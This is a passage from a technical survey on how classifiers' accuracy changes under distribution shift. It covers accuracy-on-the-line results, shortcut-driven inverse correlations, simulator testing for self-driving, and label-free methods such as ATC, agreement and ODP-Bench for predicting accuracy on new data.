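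The improvement is modest and measured on only 21 networks. With so few, a correlation of 0.75 has a 95% confidence interval from about 0.47 to 0.89.

These correlations are also much higher than the 0.24 that Taori and colleagues found on ImageNetV2, but the two groups measured different things. Laugros and colleagues used the raw drop in accuracy, without subtracting what a network's ordinary accuracy would predict. They state that the networks they compared had similar ordinary accuracy, but the set runs from the small ResNet-18 to a much larger ResNeXt-101 with extra pretraining, so general quality may explain much of the correlation. Whatever its cause, the correlation can help a developer choose between finished networks, but the 0.24 is more relevant to deciding whether to train on corrupted images.

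All these networks date from 2021 or earlier. Corruptions may be less useful for ranking newer networks, because a corruption that hardly affects any network doesn't help distinguish good ones from bad ones. *SwordBench* found in its 2026 tests that only two of 19 corruptions consistently reduced accuracy across networks.

### Accuracy on the line

Accuracy on the ordinary test set was a surprisingly good guide to how models rank on OOD data. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour classifiers to large neural networks, and plotted each model's OOD accuracy against its ID accuracy. For many shifts, the points fell close to a straight line.

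The line appears most clearly after a probit transform. Let $\Phi(z)$ be the probability that a standard normal variable is below $z$. The probit transform is the inverse, $\Phi^{-1}$, and it stretches accuracies near 0 and 1 so that they have no upper or lower limit. The pattern is then

$$\Phi^{-1}(A_Q(f)) \approx a\,\Phi^{-1}(A_P(f)) + b$$

with the same slope $a$ and intercept $b$ for every model. The table gives the share of variance that the line explains ($R^2$) for some of the shifts.

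| Training data | OOD test data | Models | $R^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.2, a repeat of the dataset | 1,060 | 0.997 |
| CIFAR-10 | The same images with artificial fog | 790 | 0.990 |
| ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | 219 | 0.996 |
| Satellite images | Later years | 162 | 0.984 |
| Camera traps, after pretraining on ImageNet | New cameras | 66 | 0.881 |
| Camera traps, without pretraining | New cameras | 63 | 0.536 |

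For example, suppose the slope is 1 and the intercept is −0.5. An ID accuracy of 0.90 has a probit of 1.28. Subtracting 0.5 gives 0.78, which corresponds to an OOD accuracy of $\Phi(0.78)$, or about 0.78. An ID accuracy of 0.95 has a probit of 1.64, which becomes 1.14, or an OOD accuracy of about 0.87. A five-point gain on the ordinary test set therefore corresponds to a gain of about nine points on the shifted one.

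Existing theory does not predict that models' in-distribution (ID) and out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracies will fall along a line. It only limits how far the two accuracies can differ for a given distance between the distributions, so models with the same ID accuracy could have very different OOD accuracies. In tests on CIFAR-10, changing a model's size, training time or amount of training data moved it along the line but not off it.

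This is compatible with the results of D'Amour and colleagues, who trained 50 copies of ResNet-50 and found that ordinary accuracy was almost useless for predicting which copy would do best on the stress tests. The ordinary accuracies of those copies had a standard deviation of 0.1 points, while the models of Miller and colleagues range from very poor to very good. A line can fit a wide range of models almost perfectly and still be no help in choosing between two that differ by a tenth of a point.

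### Why one shift gives no level for another

Every shift has its own slope and intercept. If the intercept in the example were −1.5 instead of −0.5, the same two networks would score about 41% and 56% instead of 78% and 87%. Their ranking would stay the same, but a developer who had fitted the line on the milder shift would predict about 78% for the weaker network, roughly twice its actual accuracy.

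A network's accuracy can fall much further on one real dataset than on another. On the new ImageNet images, the best network Recht and colleagues tested scored 72.2% and AlexNet scored 44.0%. Linear interpolation between these two results gives an estimate of about 64% for ResNet-50, which scores 75.9% on the original images. D'Amour and colleagues measured 25.9% for ResNet-50 on ObjectNet. The comparison is rough because ObjectNet shares only 113 classes with ImageNet, but this difference in classes is unlikely to explain a gap of 38 points.

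Fitting the line requires labelled data from the new distribution, and a developer who has that data can measure the accuracy directly. The line is more useful when a network is updated. If a hospital has already tested several versions on its own labelled scans, the developer can estimate the next version's accuracy there from its ID accuracy alone, provided it follows the same line. Pretraining can put a model on a different line from the others, as it did for the camera traps. Some researchers also try to estimate the line without labels, for example from how often several networks' predictions agree.

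### How the line can appear and disappear

Miller and colleagues propose a simple model of the data that could explain the line. In a reduced version of it, there are two equally common classes, with labels $y = 1$ and $y = -1$. Inputs have mean $y\mu$, plus Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ in every direction. A linear classifier with a weight vector $w$ of length 1 answers with the sign of $w \cdot x$, and its accuracy is

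$$A_P = \Phi\left(\frac{w \cdot \mu}{\sigma}\right)$$

Now suppose the shift multiplies the mean by $\alpha$ and the noise by $\gamma$. Then

$$\Phi^{-1}(A_Q) = \frac{\alpha}{\gamma}\,\Phi^{-1}(A_P)$$

The factor $\alpha/\gamma$ is the same for every classifier, so they all lie on one line. If the noise grows more in some directions than in others, the new accuracy also depends on which directions a classifier uses, so two classifiers with the same ID accuracy can differ on the new data. This is consistent with the line failing on CIFAR-10 images with added Gaussian noise. The added noise is equally strong in every direction, unlike the variation in ordinary images, so it changes the overall pattern of variation.

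A shortcut can even reverse the relation. Suppose there are two features, a real one and a shortcut, each with mean $y$ and noise of standard deviation 1. In the new data, the shortcut points to the wrong class. The three classifiers below differ only in how much they use the shortcut.

| Weight on real feature | Weight on shortcut | ID accuracy | Accuracy with shortcut reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
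| 1.00 | 0.00 | 84% | 84% |
| 0.94 | 0.34 | 90% | 73% |
| 0.71 | 0.71 | 92% | 50% |

Of the three classifiers, the one with the best ID accuracy does worst on the new data, where it is no better than guessing.

### Weak and inverse correlations in real data

The relation between ID and OOD accuracy can be weak, as it is on the tumour slides in WILDS. Miller and colleagues found that models with an ID accuracy of 95% ranged from about 50% (chance) to 95% at a new hospital. Much of this variation remained after they averaged each model over ten training runs. Pretraining on ImageNet didn't strengthen the correlation, but strong random changes to the training images made the spread much smaller. The hospitals differ mainly in how they stain and scan the tissue, so varied training images may make a network rely less on those details.

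Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, found inverse correlations in several real datasets, which had previously seemed to be mainly a theoretical worst case. They point out that choosing a network by its ID accuracy will then miss the best ones for OOD data. Developers choose networks this way to avoid inflating their estimates, so when the correlation is inverse, they may accurately estimate the accuracy of a network that does poorly on OOD data.

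Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) find in *Accuracy on the wrong line* that noisy data can be enough to make the correlation negative when combined with nuisance features, which are parts of the input unrelated to the correct label. To fit a wrongly labelled training image, a network has to use some irrelevant detail of that image. This may do little harm until a shift changes those details. The same can happen with shortcuts, which networks tend to favour over more complex but more reliable features.

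### Is the line a sign of a poor benchmark?

If shortcuts are common, a positive linear relationship between ID and OOD accuracy is puzzling, because networks that exploit shortcuts should do better on ID data and worse on OOD data. In *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) conclude that the shortcuts from training still work on the OOD data of many benchmarks, or at least do no harm there, so these benchmarks can't show whether a network relies on them.

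They derive necessary and sufficient conditions for a shift to reveal this reliance, and show that the line disappears when those conditions hold. One such condition, from the earlier workshop paper *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, is that on the OOD data the shortcut must correlate with the label in the opposite direction or become much less informative. When Salaudeen and colleagues checked leading OOD datasets, most still showed the line. They suggest looking for datasets in which an event such as a pandemic has changed the usual relations.

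Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) illustrates the argument with collapsed lungs. Many X-rays of the condition show a chest tube, which doctors insert after diagnosis. A network that relies on the tube will miss patients who haven't been treated yet. If doctors at a second hospital also X-ray most of these patients after inserting the tube, the network will score well there too, so testing there won't reveal the problem.

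Salaudeen's later work attributes an opposing view to Wenzel and colleagues (2022), that a correlation isn't spurious if it still holds across the whole OOD dataset. The disagreement is partly about what the benchmark is for. Someone who wants to estimate average accuracy at hospitals like the second one should include the tubes, because they will be present when the network is used. The estimate would be right on average but wouldn't show how accurate the network is for patients without tubes, for whom the diagnosis may matter most. It is fair to call such a benchmark misspecified for detecting shortcuts, but not for estimating accuracy on a similar mix of patients.

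Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, then looked for harmful shortcuts inside the same kind of benchmark. Their method, OODSelect, has four steps:

1. Train hundreds or thousands of varied networks on the same ID data.
2. Record which networks classify each OOD image correctly.
3. Using some of the networks, search for a group of OOD images on which higher ID accuracy goes with lower accuracy.
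4. Check the relation on networks that played no part in the search.

Networks trained on four collections of chest X-rays were tested on a fifth. The correlation between their ID and OOD accuracy was 0.86 across all 71,433 test images, but −0.60 on a subset of 55,000 (77%). In a camera-trap dataset, the correlation was 0.89 overall but −0.77 on a subset of about 1,000 images (16%). This subset included hidden animals and infrared pictures, while the remaining images more often showed animals in the centre of the frame in daylight. The largest subset with a correlation of −0.3 made up half of a dataset of online comments, but only 6% of a dataset of drawings.

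Most of a dataset can have a negative correlation even when the whole has a strongly positive one. Suppose one network scores 72% on 77% of the images and 40% on the rest, while a better network scores 70% and 80%. Overall accuracy is about 65% for the first network and 72% for the second. The correlation describes how consistently accuracy falls on the larger subset, and the fall can be small.

A search for a negative correlation may well find one by chance, so it matters that the result was checked on other networks. The negative correlation was weaker but remained when the networks in the search and the check had entirely different designs. Random subsets kept the positive correlation, and the most frequently misclassified images had a correlation near zero, so the method doesn't simply collect hard or mislabelled images. However, the check used the same images as the search. It shows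 that these images produce a negative correlation for many networks, but not that a developer could recognise similar images at a new hospital. Salaudeen and colleagues had language and vision models describe what the selected images had in common, but the descriptions were inconsistent.

Medical records for the X-rays showed that 68% of the selected images came from patients with certain conditions of the tissue around the lungs, compared with 61% of images overall. The difference is real but too small for a doctor to tell which patients the network will fail on.

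The pattern didn't appear in vision-language models, which learn from images and text, when the researchers used them without further training. These models' accuracy on the selected images correlated positively with their accuracy on the original ID data, with correlations from 0.62 to 1.00 depending on the dataset. Salaudeen and colleagues warn against reading this as robustness. The models may have trained on the public datasets, in which case both sets are in-distribution. Otherwise, neither set is in-distribution in the usual sense. For a hospital that uses such a model, the distinction between ID and OOD accuracy may have no clear meaning.

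### Driving in a simulator and on the road

Developers of self-driving cars want to know whether a car will stay in its lane, which a network's score on separate images may not predict. *Mind the Gap!* (Stocco et al., 2021) cites earlier work in which a network's errors on recorded images did not correlate with how well it drove. Two networks with similar error rates could drive very differently. Another group found that tests on recorded images gave more optimistic results than tests in which the network drove a simulated car.

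Small errors can add up when a network is steering. A car travelling at 20 metres per second with a heading error of one degree drifts sideways by about 35 centimetres every second. With 85 centimetres to spare on each side, it leaves its lane in under three seconds unless the network corrects the error. As the car drifts, its camera also records the road from angles that may be rare in the training data. Tests on recorded images don't capture these effects because the network's output doesn't change the next frame.

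Letting the network drive in a simulator brings back these effects, but the simulator still differs from the real world. When Stocco and colleagues tested the whole driving system, they found a measurable gap between virtual and physical driving, and they doubt whether simulator results transfer to a real vehicle. The size of such a gap probably depends on the task. Attaoui and colleagues found that random generated scenes were about as hard as real ones for streets but much easier for Mars.

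The choice of simulator also affects test results. Borg and colleagues (2020), in *Digital Twins Are Not Monozygotic*, ran the same tests of a driver-assistance system in two simulators, PreScan and Pro-SiVIC, to measure how large this effect is. Both model the physics of the scene, but they differ, so a failure in one may come from the simulator rather than the network.

*Two is Better Than One* (2023) tests the same lane-keeping network in two general-purpose simulators and prioritizes failures that occur in both. This combination predicted failures on a digital twin, a more faithful virtual copy of a particular vehicle, better than either simulator alone.

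Counting only the failures that both simulators report makes each one more likely to be real, but misses more of the real failures. As a made-up example, suppose the car would really fail in 10% of scenarios, and each simulator reports a failure in 80% of those and in 20% of the others. If the simulators err independently, a failure reported by a given simulator is real 31% of the time, and a failure reported by both is real 64% of the time. But both simulators report only 64% of the real failures, while each one alone reports 80%. In practice, two simulators may share the same simplifications, such as roads that are too clean, and then their agreement is weaker evidence. The digital twin is also virtual, so the experiment doesn't show how well the two simulators would predict failures of the physical car.

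Developers can check this for their own system by repeating some of the simulated tests on a track. If the real car passes 50 scenarios picked at random from those the network passed in simulation, they can be 95% confident that it would fail fewer than about 6% of all such scenarios. This holds only for the kinds of scenarios they simulated, and only if the track resembles the roads where the car will drive.

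## Can accuracy on new data be predicted without labels?

All the estimates so far rely on labelled data, and labelling data often takes more work than collecting it. A new camera trap can take thousands of pictures in a few weeks, but someone has to identify the animals in them. Several methods therefore try to predict a network's accuracy on the new pictures without labelling them, using the pictures themselves and labelled data from the old domains.

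| Method | What developers prepare | What they need from the new domain |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence | Labelled ID data | Unlabelled samples |
| Agreement | Two or more trained networks | Unlabelled samples |
| Agreement by verification | Several trained networks | The range of each input |
| Regression on simulated shifts | Labelled data and many altered copies of them | Unlabelled samples |
| Second opinion | Labelled ID data and a large pretrained model | Unlabelled samples |

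Most of these methods work at design time only if developers can collect samples of the new data before deployment. A hospital might hand over old scans before it buys the system, or a carmaker might record video in a country before selling cars there. Developers usually know the labels of a simulated OOD set, so they can measure accuracy directly. The methods help with simulated data only if it has no labels, like the images that ORBIT converts with CycleGAN.

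### Confidence

A classifier usually gives each class $j$ a probability $p_j(x)$ for an image $x$ and answers with the most probable class. The probability of that class is the network's confidence, $c(x) = \max_j p_j(x)$. A network is calibrated if it correctly classifies 80% of the images on which its confidence is 80%, and likewise at every other confidence level. The accuracy of a calibrated network equals its average confidence, so it can be estimated without labels. But a network calibrated on its training distribution seldom stays calibrated on a new domain (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022, *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*).

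The difference of confidences (DoC) corrects for part of this. If $\bar{c}_P$ and $\bar{c}_Q$ are the average confidences on ID data and on the new data, a simple version of the estimate is

$$\hat{A}_Q = A_P - (\bar{c}_P - \bar{c}_Q)$$

If a network is overconfident by five points on both kinds of data, the overconfidence cancels out and no longer causes an error in the estimate. If the network is more overconfident on the new data, the estimate is too high.

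Garg and colleagues propose average thresholded confidence (ATC) instead. It uses a score $s(x)$, which can be the confidence or the negative entropy, $\sum_j p_j(x)\log p_j(x)$, a measure of how concentrated the probabilities are. On labelled ID data, ATC picks the threshold $t$ at which the share of images below it equals the network's error:

$$\Pr_P[s(x) < t] = 1 - A_P$$

The estimated accuracy on the new data is the share of new images at or above the same threshold:

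$$\hat{A}_Q = \Pr_Q[s(x) \ge t]$$

Here is a made-up example with ten images from each source.

| Images | Confidence, highest first | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled ID images | 0.99, 0.98, 0.95, 0.93, 0.90, 0.84, 0.76, 0.70, 0.61, 0.52 | 0.818 |
| Unlabelled new images | 0.97, 0.91, 0.88, 0.79, 0.72, 0.66, 0.60, 0.55, 0.48, 0.41 | 0.697 |

Suppose the network gets eight of the ten ID images right. ATC then sets a threshold with two ID images below it, such as 0.65. Six of the new images are above 0.65, so ATC estimates an accuracy of 60%. DoC subtracts the 12.1-point fall in average confidence from 80%, which gives 67.9%. The average confidence alone gives 69.7%.

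The two ID images below the threshold don't have to be the two that the network got wrong. It may have been wrong about the images with confidences of 0.93 and 0.52 and right about the one with 0.61. The mistake above the threshold and the correct answer below it cancel out. In general, the error of the ATC estimate is

$$\hat{A}_Q - A_Q = \Pr_Q[s \ge t,\ \text{wrong}] - \Pr_Q[s < t,\ \text{right}]$$

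The choice of $t$ makes this difference zero on ID data, and ATC assumes that it stays zero on the new data. This assumption can fail when the network relies on a shortcut. For example, a network that recognises cows by the grass may label a horse in a green meadow as a cow with high confidence.

In tests by Garg and colleagues, ATC was two to four times as accurate as earlier methods. *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared several methods on 18 test sets and found a smaller advantage. ATC was off by 8.5 points on average, compared with 12.3 for average confidence and 12.7 for DoC.

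### Agreement between networks

If two networks predict different labels for an image, at least one of them is wrong. So if $f$ and $g$ disagree on a share $\delta$ of the new images, their error rates on those images add up to at least $\delta$. This bound needs no labels and no assumptions, but it is only a lower bound, since two networks that agree on every image could both be wrong on every image.

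To turn agreement into an estimate, researchers assume that a group of networks is calibrated as a whole. Take all the images that 80% of the networks classify as a coyote and 20% as a fox. If 80% of these images really show coyotes and the rest show foxes, a network picked at random is right with probability

$$0.8 \times 0.8 + 0.2 \times 0.2 = 0.68$$

Suppose that, on each image in a set, 80% of networks answer "coyote" and 20% answer "fox", and that 80% of the images show coyotes and the rest show foxes. The networks are then right 68% of the time on average. Two networks picked at random also agree 68% of the time, since they can both answer "coyote" or both answer "fox". Average agreement equals average accuracy for any other split of the votes too, as long as the images split the same way. If only half of the images show coyotes, the networks still agree 68% of the time but are right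 only 50% of the time.

Another version uses the linear relationship that often holds between ID and OOD accuracy across networks. Researchers have observed that agreement between networks can follow nearly the same line. When it does, developers can fit the line to many networks' agreement on old and new images, which requires no labels, and use it to estimate a network's accuracy on the new data from its ID accuracy.

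Both versions can fail because networks trained on the same data often learn the same shortcut. If they all rely on grass to recognize cows, they will agree on a wrong label for the cow on the beach.

### Agreement over a whole range of inputs

*Verifying the Generalization of Deep Learning to Out-of-Distribution Domains* (Amir, Maayan and colleagues, 2024) uses agreement between networks without any samples from the new domain. The method needs only the range of each input, such as the positions a cart can take on a longer track. It chooses between networks but doesn't estimate their accuracy.

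They rely on a verifier, a program that either finds an input with a given property or proves that none exists. For two networks $N_1$ and $N_2$ and a set of possible inputs $\Psi$, it looks for the largest difference between their outputs:

$$\mathrm{PDT}(N_1,N_2) = \max_{x\in\Psi} d(N_1(x),N_2(x))$$

Here $d$ measures how far apart two outputs are. The method then works as follows:

1. Train several networks on the same data with different random seeds, and keep those that do well on ID data.
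2. Compute the largest difference for every pair, using a binary search in which the verifier checks whether the outputs can differ by at least a given amount.
3. Give each network a disagreement score, which is its average over all its pairs.
4. Remove the 25% of networks with the highest scores, recompute the scores for the rest, and repeat until the remaining scores are similar.

Three of the four tests involved control tasks. In one, a network balanced a pole on a cart. It trained on a track that ran from −2.4 to 2.4 and was tested on a range from −10 to 10. In another, a network called Aurora set the rate at which a computer sends data over the internet, and was tested with far more congestion than in training. The fourth task was to add two of ten numbers, which were between −10 and 10 in training and between −1,000 and 1,000 in the test.

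| Task | Networks at the start | Good in the new conditions | Kept | Kept and good |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pole | 16 | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| Driving a car out of a valley | 16 | 12 | 5 | 5 |
| Aurora | 16 | 7 | 3 | 3 |
| Adding two numbers | 10 | 5 | 3 | 3 |

The method removed every bad network, along with some good ones. It worked even for the pole and Aurora, where most networks were bad, apparently because the bad ones disagreed with each other too. The addition test was easier than it looks, since Amir and colleagues had picked the five best and five worst of 50 networks.

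Replacing the verifier with 1,000 random inputs let some bad networks survive in the valley task and one version of Aurora, which suggests that rare inputs with large disagreements matter.

Verification is slow, though. The Aurora test took 24,000 queries, and 12 of them hadn't finished after 12 hours. These networks are also small, with four inputs for the pole and 30 for Aurora. A photograph has many thousands of pixel values, and nobody can describe "a wet street at night" by giving a range for each pixel value. If the ranges were wide enough to include every such photograph, most of the images within them would be noise.

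### Regression on simulated shifts

Developers can also learn the relation between some label-free statistic and accuracy from shifts that they make themselves. Deng and Zheng, in *Are Labels Always Necessary for Classifier Accuracy Evaluation?* (2020), introduced a method of this kind:

1. Take a labelled dataset and make many copies, each altered in a different way.
2. Measure the network's accuracy on each copy, which is possible because the labels still apply.
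3. Compute how far each copy is from the original data, without using the labels.
4. Fit a regression that predicts accuracy from this distance.
5. Compute the distance for the unlabelled new data and read off the predicted accuracy.

Developers can do everything except the last step before they have any data from the new domain.

Deng and Zheng measure the distance between the lists of numbers, called features, that the network computes just before its final layer. If the features have mean $\mu_0$ and covariance matrix $\Sigma_0$ on the original data, and $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ on the other set, the Fréchet distance is

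$$FD = \lVert \mu_0 - \mu \rVert^2 + \mathrm{Tr}\left(\Sigma_0 + \Sigma - 2(\Sigma_0\Sigma)^{1/2}\right)$$

With a single feature, this is the squared difference between the means plus the squared difference between the standard deviations.

Suppose four altered copies have distances of 10, 20, 30 and 40, and the network's accuracy on them is 88%, 81%, 74% and 67%. The regression line is then $95 - 0.7\,FD$, and a new dataset at a distance of 25 has an estimated accuracy of 77.5%.

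Deng and Zheng also fitted a small neural network that uses the mean and spread of the features as well as the distance. The survey *Bias Assessment and Data Drift Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (2024) reports that the network predicted accuracy better than the straight line.

The estimate is only right if the new data follow the same line as the altered copies. The distance measures how much the features have changed, but two changes of the same size can reduce accuracy by very different amounts. One might be a slight blur that moves all the features a little, and the other might make cows look like horses. Garg and colleagues found that the relation between distance and accuracy varied between kinds of shift and that the method failed on a real shift. They add that simulating the right shifts takes knowledge of the new domain that developers may not have before deployment. The survey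 describes later work that used several such distances in a regression and found that they often didn't predict the change in accuracy under natural shifts.

A line fitted to foggy images may not apply to new photographs, just as effective robustness to corruptions was a poor predictor of effective robustness to natural shifts.

*Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) mentions a related method in which developers list likely shifts at design time, simulate them and train a classifier to predict performance. The method's usefulness also depends on whether the list includes the shift that occurs.

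### Other distances and maps

Some methods use a distance without fitting a regression. SafeML, a safety-monitoring method, measures the distance between the feature distributions of the training data and recent inputs, and treats a large distance as a warning that accuracy may have fallen.

Confidence optimal transport (COT) compares the network's predictions on new data with the true label frequencies in the old data. It calculates the smallest change that would turn the predicted probabilities into definite labels with the old frequencies. If a network classifies 70% of the new pictures as coyotes, but coyotes made up 40% of the old ones, COT treats the excess as errors. This is reasonable if the label frequencies haven't changed much, but misleading if coyotes really have become more common. A variant called COTT applies a threshold to the size of each change, much as ATC does to confidence.

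O'Brien and colleagues, who studied hidden weak subgroups, instead map the network's features and divide the map into regions. They measure accuracy in each region on labelled data and count how many of the unlabelled new images fall into each. Their estimate is the average of the regional accuracies, weighted by these counts. This is the reweighting formula for known groups, with regions in place of conditions such as day and night. The method can detect that more images come from a difficult region, but it assumes that accuracy within each region stays the same.

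### A test on 29 datasets

Until recently, researchers mostly tested these methods on a few datasets, with an emphasis on corrupted images. *ODP-Bench* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested ten methods on 29 OOD datasets and 1,444 trained networks, including 109 for ImageNet, 57 for CIFAR-10 and 90 for the WILDS camera traps.

The tests also covered five methods besides ATC, DoC, COT, COTT and the line version of agreement. Neighbourhood invariance measures how often a network's answer stays the same when the image changes slightly. The nuclear norm and MaNo both measure the magnitude of the matrix of all predicted probabilities. Dispersion measures how far apart the predicted classes lie in the network's features, and MDE computes an "energy" from the network's outputs.

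Not all ten methods produce an accuracy, so Yu, Li and colleagues score them by how well they rank the networks. If $d_i$ is the difference between network $i$'s predicted rank and its true rank among $n$ networks, Spearman's rank correlation is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

$\rho$ is 1 for a perfect ranking and −1 for a perfectly reversed one. They call a method effective on a dataset if $\rho$ is above 0.7. The table shows four of the stronger methods plus DoC on 12 of the 29 datasets. The last column shows how many of all ten methods are effective on each dataset.

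| OOD test data | ATC | DoC | Neighbourhood invariance | Agreement | COTT | Effective |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrupted CIFAR-10 | 0.95 | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 9 |
| Corrupted CIFAR-100 | 0.95 | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.97 | 0.99 | 9 |
| ImageNet-C, highest severity | 0.93 | 0.56 | 0.79 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 4 |
| New backgrounds (NICO++) | 0.97 | 0.74 | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.97 | 9 |
| ImageNetV2 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.85 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 5 |
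| Satellite images | 0.96 | 0.17 | 0.30 | 0.86 | 0.96 | 4 |
| WILDS camera traps | 0.67 | 0.34 | 0.54 | 0.51 | 0.62 | 0 |
| Caltech camera traps | 0.37 | 0.28 | 0.36 | 0.42 | −0.06 | 0 |
| Tumour slides | 0.30 | −0.51 | −0.51 | −0.64 | 0.67 | 2 |
| Waterbirds on land | 0.22 | 0.83 | −0.19 | 0.47 | −0.88 | 1 |
| Blond men (CelebA) | 0.39 | 0.37 | 0.03 | 0.16 | −0.83 | 0 |
| Ill women, chest X-rays (CheXpert) | 0.05 | −0.75 | −0.79 | −0.53 | −0.85 | 1 |

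Yu, Li and colleagues conclude that the methods do well on synthetic corruptions and generally fail on natural shifts. This is right for a typical method but slightly understates the best ones. Agreement was effective on 20 of the 29 datasets, ATC on 19 and COTT on 18, and most of those datasets have natural shifts. The methods also don't always do well on synthetic corruptions, since only two were effective on corrupted images from TinyImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet. But the best methods failed on camera traps and often on medical images, where someone might want to deploy a network.

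The average across methods also makes the results look slightly worse than they are. MDE had a negative correlation on 23 of the 29 datasets, including −0.83 on corrupted CIFAR-10, so its ranking would often have been useful if reversed.

However, some of the high correlations are less impressive than they look. The networks' accuracies on ImageNet and ImageNetV2 fall almost exactly on a line, so a developer could rank the networks nearly as well by their ordinary test scores, without using the new images. The ten methods don't include this baseline. Unlabelled data would be most useful for ranking networks on the tumour slides, where ID accuracy is a poor guide. The highest correlation there was 0.80, for COT, and the correlation for agreement was −0.64.

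A method's estimates can also have a high rank correlation with the true accuracies and still be far from them. If a method predicts 90%, 85% and 80% for three networks whose accuracies are 60%, 55% and 50%, its rank correlation is 1, but every estimate is 30 percentage points too high.

### Why the subgroups are so hard

The three datasets at the bottom of the table each consist of one group on which networks tend to do badly. Most blond people in the CelebA training photos are women, so networks learn to associate blond hair with female faces. These networks then confidently classify blond men as not blond. A method that relies on confidence will overestimate the accuracy of the networks that make this mistake most confidently.

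All the examples in each of these groups also share one correct label, such as "blond". COT and COTT assume that the label frequencies stay roughly the same, which may explain why they rank the networks almost in reverse. Yu, Li and colleagues acknowledge that testing these two methods on these groups is somewhat unfair.

To check whether small groups are a problem in themselves, they tested five methods separately on each category of PACS, a dataset of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches. The average correlation per category was between 0.64 and 0.79. So the methods can handle a subset with a single label, and they seem to fail on groups like blond men because of the shortcut.

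The good results on NICO++ fit this explanation. Its images differ mainly in their backgrounds, and other researchers had found that the relation between image and label changes less in NICO++ than in similar datasets.

Earlier papers often reported correlations above 0.95, partly because they compared only networks of the same design. ODP-Bench compares networks of different designs, as a developer choosing among available networks would have to. ATC, neighbourhood invariance and COTT worked better on PACS for networks pretrained on images and captions than for networks pretrained on labelled images, perhaps because captions make the networks less overconfident.

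### Do the newer methods close the gap?

Several researchers have proposed improvements. *ALSA* (Liu, Baktashmotlagh and colleagues, 2025) uses logits, the raw scores that a network turns into probabilities. Adding the same number to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so the probabilities contain less information than the logits.

ALSA learns a set of reference points, called anchors, from labelled ID data. Anchor $j$ has a position $a_j$ among the logits, a strength $p_j$, which is positive near correct answers and negative near wrong ones, and a number $v_j$ that controls how quickly its influence fades. The estimated probability that the network is right about an image with logits $z$ is

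$$\sigma\left(\sum_j p_j \exp\left(-v_j^2\,\mathrm{dist}(z,a_j)^2\right)\right)$$

where $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. If an image is too far from all the anchors, ALSA uses the probability of a lucky guess instead. The average over all new images is the estimated accuracy.

The table gives the average error of the estimates in percentage points.

| OOD test data | ATC | COT | ALSA |
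|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10.1, a repeat of the dataset | 1.3 | 3.0 | 1.2 |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10 | 2.3 | 3.2 | 4.2 |
| Corrupted CIFAR-100 | 3.9 | 2.4 | 6.6 |
| ImageNetV2 | 0.8 | 9.6 | 3.2 |
| MNIST-M, altered digits | 13.6 | 5.0 | 3.1 |
| Office objects from another source | 41.6 | 11.4 | 7.8 |

ALSA's main advantage is that it avoids very large errors. ATC or COT does better on three of the six sets, but ATC is off by over 40 points on the office objects. A developer can't tell beforehand which case applies, so a method with a smaller worst error is attractive. ALSA still assumes that the same logits mean the same chance of being right on new data, and that assumption fails for blond men.

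It is also unclear how much the extra information in the logits helps. ALSA measures the distance between two lists of logits by the angle between them, so it ignores their overall size, which affects the probabilities. For example, logits of (1, 0) and (10, 0) have a distance of zero, but the corresponding confidences are 73% and almost 100%.

Li, Zhao and colleagues propose FRAP, a method that compares the tested network's predictions with those of a foundation model (a large model trained on broad data), either CLIP or a similar model called SigLIP. FRAP first rescales the foundation model's probabilities to match those of the tested network as closely as possible. It then averages the two sets of probabilities, giving more weight to the more confident model, and measures how well the tested network agrees with this average. Finally, it applies a threshold chosen on ID data, as ATC does.

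With CLIP, FRAP's estimates were off by 6.5 points on average over the 18 test sets, compared with 6.7 for COTT, the best older method. FRAP did best on six of the sets, including natural variants of CIFAR-10, where its error was 2.1 points. On handwritten digits, its error was 12.4 points, while plain average confidence was off by 2.0.

The choice of foundation model and scaling changes FRAP's error by more than the 0.2 points that separate it from COTT. With SigLIP, FRAP's average error was 7.3 points, or 5.7 with a fixed scaling. When Li, Zhao and colleagues replaced the foundation model with random probabilities, the error rose only to 8.1 points, still slightly below ATC's 8.5. Some of FRAP's advantage over ATC therefore doesn't come from the foundation model's predictions. Li, Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that FRAP depends on how well the foundation model itself performs on the new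 data. Their tests include satellite images but no camera traps, tumour slides or groups like those in CelebA, so they don't show whether FRAP works where the older methods failed in ODP-Bench.

An average error of 6.5 points is also large compared with the error from labelling a few images. If a network is 80% accurate and a developer labels 25 random images from the new domain, the standard error is 8 points and the average error about 6.4 points. If the network is 50% accurate, a similar error requires about 40 images. The comparison is rough, because FRAP's error varies widely between datasets. But a developer who has unlabelled scans from a new hospital could probably pay a doctor to label a few dozen of them, and this method would not depend on how the scans differ from the old ones.

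### The same data with different causes

Leest and colleagues show that the same observed change can call for two different estimates. They study models that make predictions from tabular data, such as which subscribers of a music service will cancel. If the recorded listening time falls, subscribers may be listening less, in which case more of them will cancel. But a database fault may instead have replaced some listening times with zeros while subscribers behave as before. The recorded times can look the same in both cases.

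They tried two existing methods on such data. Importance weighting gives more weight to labelled subscribers who resemble the current ones, which is appropriate if the subscribers have changed. Optimal transport, used differently here than in COT, matches current subscribers to old ones and keeps the old labels, which is appropriate if only the way the data is recorded has changed. The table gives the average error in the estimated F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1.

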